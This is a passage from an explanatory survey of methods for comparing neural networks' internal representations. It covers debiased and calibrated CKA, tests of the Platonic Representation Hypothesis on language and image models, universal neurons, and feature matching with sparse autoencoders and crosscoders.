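where *R*ᵢ is the sum of row *i* and *T* is the sum of the whole table. The score is then the same cosine as before, computed from *K̃* and *L̃*. It can be slightly negative, and for unrelated networks it scatters around 0. Debiasing took Tang and colleagues' 0.976 down to 0.001.

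Murphy and colleagues show how much this can matter with real data. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA barely fell, while debiased CKA fell to zero. Only debiased CKA reproduced the established finding that early visual areas of the brain resemble the early layers of such networks.

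They also point out that Kornblith and colleagues proposed debiasing in an updated version of the original CKA paper, yet publications kept using the uncorrected measure. Some recent work does use the correction. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses it even with 25,000 inputs and widths of at most 2,048, where ordinary CKA would have a baseline of 0.08 at worst. It reports a debiased score of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

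In Gröger and colleagues' tests, debiased and shuffle-calibrated CKA gave nearly the same results. Debiasing is simpler and needs no threshold. Shuffling works for any measure and, unlike debiasing, can also correct a score that is the maximum over layers.

Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited sample of inputs, but not for having a limited sample of units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then comes out too low. If both systems have participation ratio γ and the researcher records *Q* units from each, the score is approximately

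true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/*Q*)

With γ = 300 and 200 recorded units, two perfectly aligned systems would score 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out every term that pairs a unit with itself, which removes most of the error.

This is mainly a problem for neuroscientists, who can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Someone studying an artificial network can usually record every unit. But if the units of a trained layer behave like random draws from a much larger pool, then networks of width 256, 1,024 and 4,096 that draw on the same pool, with γ = 300, would get debiased scores of 0.46, 0.77 and 0.93, so wider models would again look more alike. Whether that is an error depends on the question. The narrow networks do differ from each other, but because of their size and not because of what they have learned to represent.

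Even Chun and colleagues' estimator has a small remaining bias, because CKA involves a square root and a division, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related quantity that does have one, Centered Kernel Distance (CKD):

CKD² = ‖*K*‖² + ‖*L*‖² − 2 Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ

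Here *K* and *L* are centered and each is divided by its network's number of units, and the sums are averages over pairs of inputs. CKD is the distance between the two tables, while CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. Xiong and colleagues show that the error of their estimator shrinks as researchers sample more inputs and more units, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. They advise using about as many inputs as units, since adding only inputs or only units eventually stops reducing the error. Tang and colleagues describe 200 inputs as typical for detecting copied language models, which is far fewer than this advice calls for.

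Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation in a network quadruples every entry in its table, so the network and its doubled copy have a large CKD even though their CKA is 1. CKD also has no fixed value for unrelated networks, because their CKD² is ‖*K*‖² + ‖*L*‖², which varies from pair to pair. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is a better measure overall, and they suggest shuffling as one way to test whether two representations differ at all.

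Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, avoid the problem by choosing a measure with a fixed baseline. Their Triplet Similarity Index is the share of input triplets that two networks order the same way, for example by both placing sentence A closer to B than to C. Barring ties, unrelated networks match on half the triplets, regardless of their widths or the number of inputs. The index also resists the single-point manipulation that can push CKA to nearly 0, because moving one input out of 1,000 affects only 0.3% of the triplets. The maximum score over many layers would still need calibrating.

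### What calibration cannot fix

A score that beats the shuffled baseline shows that the match between rows matters. It does not show why.

Two networks can score as similar simply because they received the same inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, scrambled an image-recognition network twice by adding large random numbers to its weights. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a version with further training on similar images scored only 0.95. With so few photographs, chance probably inflated both scores. But correcting the scores by shuffling would not remove the similarity that comes from the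 photographs themselves, because shuffling removes that similarity from the baseline too.

To correct the score, Cui and colleagues compute a third table, *K*⁰, of similarities between the raw inputs. They find the multiple of *K*⁰ that best predicts *K*, subtract it from *K*, do the same for *L*, and compute CKA from what remains. The scrambled pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

The correction also worked on text. Cui and colleagues gave a multilingual language model further training in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and expected it to change more when the language was less like English. The rank correlation between language similarity and representational similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. This was a small test, with only four languages.

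The correction helps much less in deep layers. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues checked whether 50 networks trained on small photographs were recognizably more similar to a network trained on a larger collection than random networks were to each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA detected this greater similarity for between 0% and 28% of the 50 networks, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks, while corrected CKA detected it for all of them. From the fifth block on, corrected CKA never detected it for more than 4%. The deep layers may actually differ, since the two collections contain different kinds of objects. Alternatively, input similarity may affect deep layers in ways that simple subtraction cannot capture.

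Clustered inputs cause a similar problem. Suppose half of 1,000 inputs are news articles and half are Python code. Any two networks that distinguish prose from code will represent news articles as similar to each other. Shuffling news with code destroys this shared pattern, so the networks' score will easily beat the baseline. The guarantee of at most 5% false alarms holds only if the inputs are interchangeable, which these are not. Gröger and colleagues solve this by shuffling only within groups, news with news and code with code. That works only if the researcher knows the groups, and a large collection of text can have many, by topic, language, length or source.

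Finally, nobody knows what a particular score above zero means. A calibrated score of 0.5 is halfway between the critical value and a perfect match, but two models with that score are not necessarily half alike in what they know or can do. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, and they do not compare the sizes of CKA and nearest-neighbor scores.

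Tang and colleagues found this problem when they examined REEF, a method for detecting copied language models that treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. They compared seven models, none of them derived from another, on 200 questions. Even with debiased CKA, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, and the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46. In a separate comparison at layer 18, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7b, a different model from the same developer.

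## Does greater similarity mean greater capability?

A calibrated score shows whether two networks are more similar than expected by chance. But ranking networks by their similarity to a strong reference network makes sense only if networks become more similar as they improve. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that they do, and several groups have tested this prediction.

### The hypothesis

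Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their developers use different training data, objectives, or kinds of input, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and Huh and colleagues conjectured that a network trained on enough of them recovers something about the objects.

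Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on almost any difference between them, such as wheels. If it also has to name breeds, judge distances and describe scenes, far fewer representations will work, so two networks that can do all of this are more likely to have similar ones. The second is size. If there is a best representation, two small networks may both be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both come close. The third is a bias toward simple solutions. A large network could fit its training data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favor simple ones, and they think this tendency grows stronger with size.

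The argument covers only networks that have to perform many different tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may never have much in common. They also concede that some of the convergence may come from the habits of AI researchers, who often aim for humanlike systems and favor designs that suit the available hardware.

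They also give one candidate for the endpoint. Imagine that the world is a sequence of separate events, and that each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one caption. Now take a contrastive network, a type that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that the best such network represents observations *a* and *b* so that

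⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + constant

The left side is the dot product of the two activations, the same quantity that fills the similarity tables in CKA. On the right, *P*(*a*) is how often *a* occurs overall, and *P*(*a* | *b*) is how often it occurs near *b*. Suppose beaches appear in 1% of all photographs but in 40% of those taken close in time to a photograph of a sandcastle. The ratio is 40, and its logarithm is about 3.7. If beaches appear in only 0.1% of the photographs taken close in time to one of a snowplow, the logarithm is −2.3. The network therefore represents beaches as similar to sandcastles and dissimilar to snowplows.

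Each event has one photograph and one caption, so captions about beaches and sandcastles occur together exactly as often as photographs of them do. A network trained only on captions would learn the same similarity between every pair of events as a network trained only on photographs.

Real photographs and captions do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that an image can hardly convey a belief in free speech, and that words leave out much of what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. They expect networks that learn from such different inputs to align only up to some limit. But they give one encouraging example from real data. When they arranged colors by how often they occur together in photographs, the layout roughly matched the layout from language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colors.

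### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues sorted 78 image models into groups by their average score on a benchmark of varied image tasks. They then used the nearest-neighbor score on photographs of places to measure how alike the models in each group were. Models were more alike in the groups that solved more tasks, while weak models differed from each other in many ways.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with image models, using 1,024 images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations aligned with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also aligned more closely with language models. CLIP, an image model whose training included captions, had the highest alignment. Training it further, only to classify ImageNet photographs, lowered its alignment.

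Finally, they plotted language models' scores on two benchmarks against the models' alignment with DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabeled photographs. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, stayed low until alignment reached a threshold, then rose suddenly.

These trends are suggestive, but the alignment was small. The highest score between a language model and an image model was 0.16, meaning the two models shared on average 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbors. By chance, they would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

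### Alignment as a capability score

If the trends were reliable, a researcher could estimate a language model's capability without asking it any questions:

1. Choose a reference model, such as DINOv2, and a set of captioned images.
2. Give the images to the reference and the captions to the language model. Compute the nearest-neighbor score for every pair of layers, keep the highest, and calibrate it for the search over layers.
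3. Do the same for models with known benchmark scores, and fit a line relating alignment to those scores.
4. Use the line to convert a new model's alignment into an expected benchmark score.

Suppose that, among known models, an alignment of 0.10 corresponds to 50% on HellaSwag and an alignment of 0.15 to 80%. Linear interpolation would then give an estimate of 68% for a new model with an alignment of 0.13.

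This procedure needs no answer key, and the same captions would work for every benchmark whose scores correlate with alignment. It would also give the raw similarity score the direction and scale it lacks, although both come from benchmarks.

An estimate of capability from alignment can be no more accurate than the fitted line it relies on. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, fitted such lines to 19 of the language models that Huh and colleagues had used. Alignment shared 75% of its variation with HellaSwag scores, which is fairly good, but only 34% with GSM8K scores. The sudden rise in math scores is a further problem. Where the curve is steep, a tiny difference in alignment corresponds to a large difference in ability, and where it is flat, alignment can grow without any improvement in math.

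### Neighborhoods or distances

The choice of similarity measure also matters. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs). For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking on text prediction. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For the nearest-neighbor score, it stayed near 0.85.

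The drop probably occurs because more capable language models also tend to be wider and deeper, and raw CKA rises with width and depth even when networks are unrelated. Sorting these models by their raw CKA with an image model would have ranked them well by capability, but largely because raw CKA reflects their size.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not necessarily on how far apart those neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. When they compared distances using a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, they found no alignment after calibration. Their hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, which holds that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbors, but they can agree on neighbors without agreeing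 on distances. For example, if three inputs lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one network and at 1, 4 and 9 in another, both networks rank the three in the same order.

CKA differs from nearest-neighbor measures in two ways, since it covers all pairs of inputs and also depends on the sizes of the distances between them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences with a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores the sizes of the distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common.

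On the same 204 pairs, this score grew with model size much as the nearest-neighbor score did. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers then gave each shared link or neighbor a weight that shrinks when the two networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two networks' distances, each divided by a typical distance in that network. A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at *τ* = 1, 0.39 at *τ* = 0.1 and nearly zero at *τ* = 0.01.

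| Strictness | Share of neighbor score that remains | Share of tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| *τ* = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| *τ* = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter test always lowers the weights. More importantly, similarity also grew less steeply with model size as the test became stricter, for both neighbors and trees. You and colleagues conclude that relations between inputs converge, both locally and across the dataset, while distances converge much less.

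The claim about the whole dataset is weaker than it looks because the tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor score with *k* = 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the study's pairs of image and language models, such links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. The networks shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

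### Is the missing CKA trend real?

Shi and colleagues also question the result that started this debate. When a researcher reports the highest CKA over all pairs of layers, the calibration threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the highest actual score. Suppose a small and a large language model give these results against the same image model:

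| | Highest CKA over layer pairs | Highest chance level over layer pairs | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| Large model | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23 |

The large model now looks less similar to the image model than the small one does. But if the large model's CKA of 0.50 came from a layer pair whose own chance level was only 0.10, that pair alone would have a calibrated score of 0.44.

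Something like this happened with the LLaMA-1 language models. Calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the activations of each model separately. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. They regard whether the overall layout converges as an open question. The nearest-neighbor score avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. Debiased CKA also avoids it because its chance level is always zero.

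Their broader proposal, the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, is that these groups reach conflicting conclusions because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test requires agreement on all distances, a weaker one requires agreement only on their order, and a still weaker one requires agreement only on nearest neighbors. The Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from nearest neighbors, one of the weakest kinds. Ordering the tests resolves much of the dispute, but it doesn't show which kind of agreement, if any, is related to capability.

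Some of their mathematics suggests that equally capable networks need not agree on distances. They analyze linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Two of these can reconstruct equally well and still have a CKA below 1, because their random starting weights affect the distances. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference, but more training data does not. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, they prove that two networks with different objectives can agree on the order of all distances while CKA stays below 1. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions, so the theorems show only what can happen.

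### Larger comparison sets

An item's nearest neighbor in a set of 1,024 may not be very close to it. If the set contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbor, both for an image model and for a language model that reads the captions. In a set of millions, the image model may instead match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. The two models would then disagree, even though both matches are sensible.

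Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set in which the models look for neighbors, using DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLLaMA.

| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor score, *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest-neighbor score, *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With 15 million items and ten neighbors per input in each model, the two models shared about one neighbor for every 12 inputs. Chance would give only about one for every 150,000. The score was stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the items as the set grew.

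The link between alignment and capability followed the same pattern. With a million items and *k* = 10, the more capable language models no longer aligned noticeably better with DINOv2 than the less capable ones. When *k* was 1% of the set, or about 10,000 neighbors, the more capable models again aligned better.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. If the set grows while *k* stays at 10, the ten nearest neighbors lie closer to the input, so the measure compares the models over shorter distances, where small disagreements can replace one neighbor with another. Koepke and colleagues describe the effect similarly, and both groups find stable scores when *k* grows with the set. But scale alone does not explain why agreement fell so much less between models of the same kind. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbor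 for 59% to 62% of inputs regardless of set size, up to a million items. This contrast suggests that image models and language models organize fine details differently.

Koepke and colleagues looked for the source of this difference using ImageNet photographs with detailed, machine-written captions. Longer captions improved the agreement between image and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. At that length, their agreement by RSA was only 51% to 58% of what image models reached with each other. The agreement was concentrated in the broadest features of the representations. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three directions in which each model's activations varied most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Models of the same kind agreed on the other directions, so those directions were not noise.

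This partly answers the question that Huh and colleagues left open about the gap between 0.16 and 1. Much of the gap appears to be a real difference. The result also suggests that alignment with an image model mainly reflects whether a language model sorts the world into the same broad categories, such as cars, dogs and buildings. Once a language model does that well, there may be little left for the score to measure.

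### Testing the trend on newer models

The best test of a capability score is whether it works on models released after the score was proposed. Koepke and colleagues collected 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. They fitted a line to the 19 older models to predict alignment with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, then checked whether the newer models fell on it.

They measured the fit with *R*²:

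*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the line) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

A value of 1 means the line predicts every recent model's alignment perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the recent models' average alignment for each one. Below 0, it does worse. At −1.75, for example, the line's squared errors total 2.75 times those from guessing the average.

| Benchmark | Older models, nearest neighbors | Recent models, nearest neighbors | Recent models, calibrated RSA | Recent models, calibrated CKA |
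|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K (math) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The trend partly held on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but only with the nearest-neighbor score. It did not hold on any of the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Recent models that outperformed Llama-3-70B, the best of the older models, did not align better with DINOv2, and some aligned worse.

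*R*² can exaggerate a failure of this kind. If the recent models all have nearly the same alignment, guessing the average is very accurate, so even small errors in the line's predictions produce a large negative *R*². Alignment would still be a poor capability score in that case, because it could not rank models that differ a lot in mathematical ability.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the recent models departed from the line because of instruction training, which teaches a model to behave as an assistant. They separated 25 recent base models from 20 that had received this training, and *R*² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Wikitext. They also tried four sizes of DINOv2 as the reference, and alignment leveled off with all of them.

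The captions may be partly responsible. This test used the original Wikipedia captions, which are short, and even language models agreed with each other less on these than on longer ones. A better language model cannot extract much more from a caption that contains little information. The trend might continue with better captions, or with image models that improve alongside the language models. Koepke and colleagues leave the second case to future work.

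For now, the relationship holds best where it is least useful. Recent models score so highly on some tests, including HellaSwag, that these tests barely separate them. An internal score that tracks HellaSwag has the same weakness unless it keeps rising after HellaSwag scores level off. The evidence from the stronger models suggests that alignment with DINOv2 does not keep rising.

### A language model as the reference

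One could instead compare language models with a strong language model. All the models would then process the same text, so differences between images and captions would not matter.

The trouble is that language models' representations are already very similar. Koepke and colleagues compared six models from different families on captions of photographs within the same ImageNet category, such as one breed of dog. This is a demanding test because the captions differ only in detail. The models ordered the captions by similarity in nearly the same way, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between models. Image models from two different families reached only about 0.82 on the photographs.

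If every model scores between 0.94 and 0.98 against any reference, the whole ranking spans at most 0.04. Choosing another layer or set of captions could easily change a model's score by that much.

Other measures and inputs show larger differences between models. The two OpenLLaMA models had different nearest neighbors for roughly 40% of inputs, and the debiased CKA scores of Tang and colleagues' seven unrelated models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. But larger differences help us compare capabilities only if they track capability. In Tang and colleagues' results, a base model was not even most similar to its own instruction-tuned version, so other things seem to affect the scores too.

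The high agreement may partly reflect the choice of inputs. All the models can interpret a caption about a dog, so their representations of it need not differ much. Problems that only some of the models can solve might distinguish the models better, but choosing those problems requires a benchmark.

### Why networks grow alike, and what follows

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation that fits many of these findings. They propose that a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each attribute the object has:

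activation = Σ (weight of attribute × direction of attribute) + error

An object's attributes are the same for every network, but the directions, weights and errors differ between networks. A dog and a wolf share fur, four legs and sharp teeth, while a dog and a truck share almost nothing, so any network with small errors will place the dog closer to the wolf than to the truck. How much closer depends on how heavily the network weights fur, so two networks can have the same nearest neighbors for an object but different distances to them.

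Bangachev and colleagues support each part of the model with an experiment. To isolate the attributes, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These sparse versions often aligned better between image and language models than the original activations did. To reduce differences that come from the networks themselves, they subtracted each model's average activation and scaled all activations to the same length, which consistently raised alignment. To study the errors, they compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words. The models agreed more about frequent words, and the pattern was consistent with an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have half the error.

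Under this account, better models were more alike in 2024 because they had learned from more data, so their errors were smaller. The trend should also level off, since errors cannot shrink below zero. A network whose representations of common things are already accurate could go on to learn algebra or programming without becoming much more similar to an image model. The expected leveling off matches what Koepke and colleagues found, but does not prove that the explanation is right.

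Across 30 models, the attribute directions overlapped less in wider models, probably because there is more room to keep them apart. Less overlap means less interference between attributes, so Bangachev and colleagues think some of the extra similarity between wide models is not due to chance.

Even if networks are converging on similar representations, those representations may not reflect reality. Landau and Keren note that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. The measurements support the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Similar training data could produce this similarity, and Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain the broad agreement between image and language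 models.

A capability score based on similarity can still work despite this objection, because it only requires similarity to rise with ability, whatever the cause. But the cause affects how reliable the score will be on new models. If similarity rises because networks represent the world more accurately, it should keep rising as they improve. If it rises because they train on more of the same web pages, it may stop rising once they have all trained on those pages.

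Landau and Keren look instead at how a network uses its activations, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In Shea's view, an internal state represents something because of the role it reliably plays in the system's success, and a system can acquire such states through learning or design as well as evolution. Two networks could then use similar activations differently, or use different activations for the same purpose. Landau and Keren therefore doubt that it makes sense to assess what a network represents without reference to any task.

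## Matching features across models

A similarity score can show that two language models arrange the same captions in nearly the same way, but not which properties of the captions either model represents. To identify those properties, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that respond to an identifiable property of the input, such as French text or a date. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that different networks learn analogous features and circuits. The last of these claims is called universality.

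If different models draw their features from a common set, researchers could catalogue that set, much like a periodic table, and look up each new model's features in it. They could then report that one model has a feature for chemical bonds and another lacks it, which is far more informative than a similarity score of 0.6. Unlike a similarity score, this comparison would also seem to show which model is better, since having a feature sounds better than lacking it.

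### Neurons that recur

Early searches looked for features in single neurons, the units in the feedforward part of each layer. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, ran 100 million tokens of text through them, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others.

For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in the other copies with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer and again took the highest correlation. They called a neuron universal if its best match exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The copies had the same design and training data, which made matches easier to find.

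The few universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appear early in training and tend to stay universal, and that switching off all the other neurons barely changes the model's predictions.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) had already matched units across eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. It kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. This method typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as object contours, parts and colors. The paper does not report what share of all units the matched ones made up. It warns that correlation can produce false matches. In one image of a dog whose tongue was not visible, matched units in two models both responded where the tongue would normally be.

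In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for these neurons in much larger models, matching neurons between families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match would fall by about four fifths. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

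Dravid and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited capacity. They suppose that the *r*-th most useful feature has an importance proportional to *r*^(−*β*), with *β* above 1, and that the total separation a network can maintain between features is proportional to *N*. The most useful features then get neurons nearly to themselves, and the rest share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network. As the network grows, some of the added capacity further separates features that were already separate, so the number of separate features grows only as *N*^(1/*β*). The measured exponents would put *β* between about 1.4 and 2.

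Counting universal neurons would therefore rank models largely by size, much as raw CKA did. Comparing what the neurons respond to may be more informative. In larger Pythia models, the recurring neurons responded more to code and mathematics, even though every Pythia model had trained on the same mix of text. One such neuron could pick JavaScript functions out of a multilingual code collection almost perfectly. Dravid and colleagues did not test whether models with more of these code-responsive neurons are better at programming, which a capability comparison would need to establish.

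### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two units represents dogs as (1, 0), French text as (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code as (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit stands for one property, since the first falls for both French and code, and the second rises for French and falls for code. But if only one or two of the properties are usually present at a time, it is possible to work out which.

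A sparse autoencoder does this automatically. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder, which a researcher trains on the activations of one layer:

*f* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *x* is the layer's activations for one token, and *f* is a much longer list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The function *σ* sets negative values to zero. Each column of *D* is a feature's direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Together the directions form a dictionary. Training minimizes

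‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for using many features)

In the older type, called ReLU, the penalty is usually the sum of the entries of *f*, known as an L1 penalty. The newer TopK type keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, often 16,384 features or more.

Theory gives some reason to expect different models to yield the same features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that a set of underlying variables, such as which objects are in a picture, generates the data. They argue that a network that learns its task perfectly must represent the relevant variables linearly. If only a few variables are active in each input, sparse coding can then recover them in some arbitrary order, so two networks trained on data generated by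 the same variables should yield the same features. Real training does not reach a perfect solution, and an autoencoder may not find the best sparse code, so experiments are needed to show how far the argument applies.

### Matching two dictionaries

To compare the features of two models, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a layer of each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record the value of every feature at every token. If the models split text into different tokens, line up the points at which both have read the same words.
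3. Correlate every feature of model A with every feature of model B. With 16,384 features each, that makes about 268 million correlations.
4. Pair each feature with its best match. A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each is the other's best match, or lets each feature appear in only one pair.
5. Repeat the matching with a random baseline, and count only the pairs that clearly beat it.

The baseline matters because the highest of 16,384 correlations will be fairly high even if none of the pairs is a real match, particularly for features that are active on only a few tokens. Searching many layers inflated CKA for the same reason.

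*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched features between separately trained language models and found that the features span similar spaces across models. But Ognev, Vasson and colleagues report in *SharedSAE* (2026) that matching after training finds partners for only a minority of features. The unmatched features might reflect differences between the dictionaries rather than between the models.

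### One dictionary for several models

One way to avoid matching separate dictionaries is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder, the best-known version, gives each feature one value per token but a separate direction in each model:

activations of A ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

activations of B ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ

Feature *j* has a direction *a*ⱼ in model A and *b*ⱼ in model B, and the size of each direction shows whether that model has the feature. The ratio ‖*a*ⱼ‖ / (‖*a*ⱼ‖ + ‖*b*ⱼ‖) is about 0.5 for a feature that matters equally to both models and 1 for a feature only A has.

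A feature that looks exclusive to one model may be shared by both, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with its chat-trained version. An L1 crosscoder adds a penalty of *f*ⱼ(‖*a*ⱼ‖ + ‖*b*ⱼ‖) for each active feature, which can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

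The penalty can reduce a weak feature's contribution to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit. For the chat model, training minimizes (1.0 − *c*)² + 0.3*c* over nonnegative contributions *c*, which gives *c* = 0.85. For the base model, it minimizes (0.1 − *c*)² + 0.3*c*, which gives *c* = 0. The crosscoder therefore represents the feature as exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a tenth of the strength.

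The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature into two entries, one for each model. If the feature has directions of length 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the feature has one shared entry or two separate ones.

Minder and colleagues checked 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each feature, they calculated how much of it was needed to explain the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. Most showed at least one of the two problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided both, because it has no penalty on the length of directions and a split feature uses up two of its limited slots. The features it identified as chat-only included ones for false information and for refusing requests.

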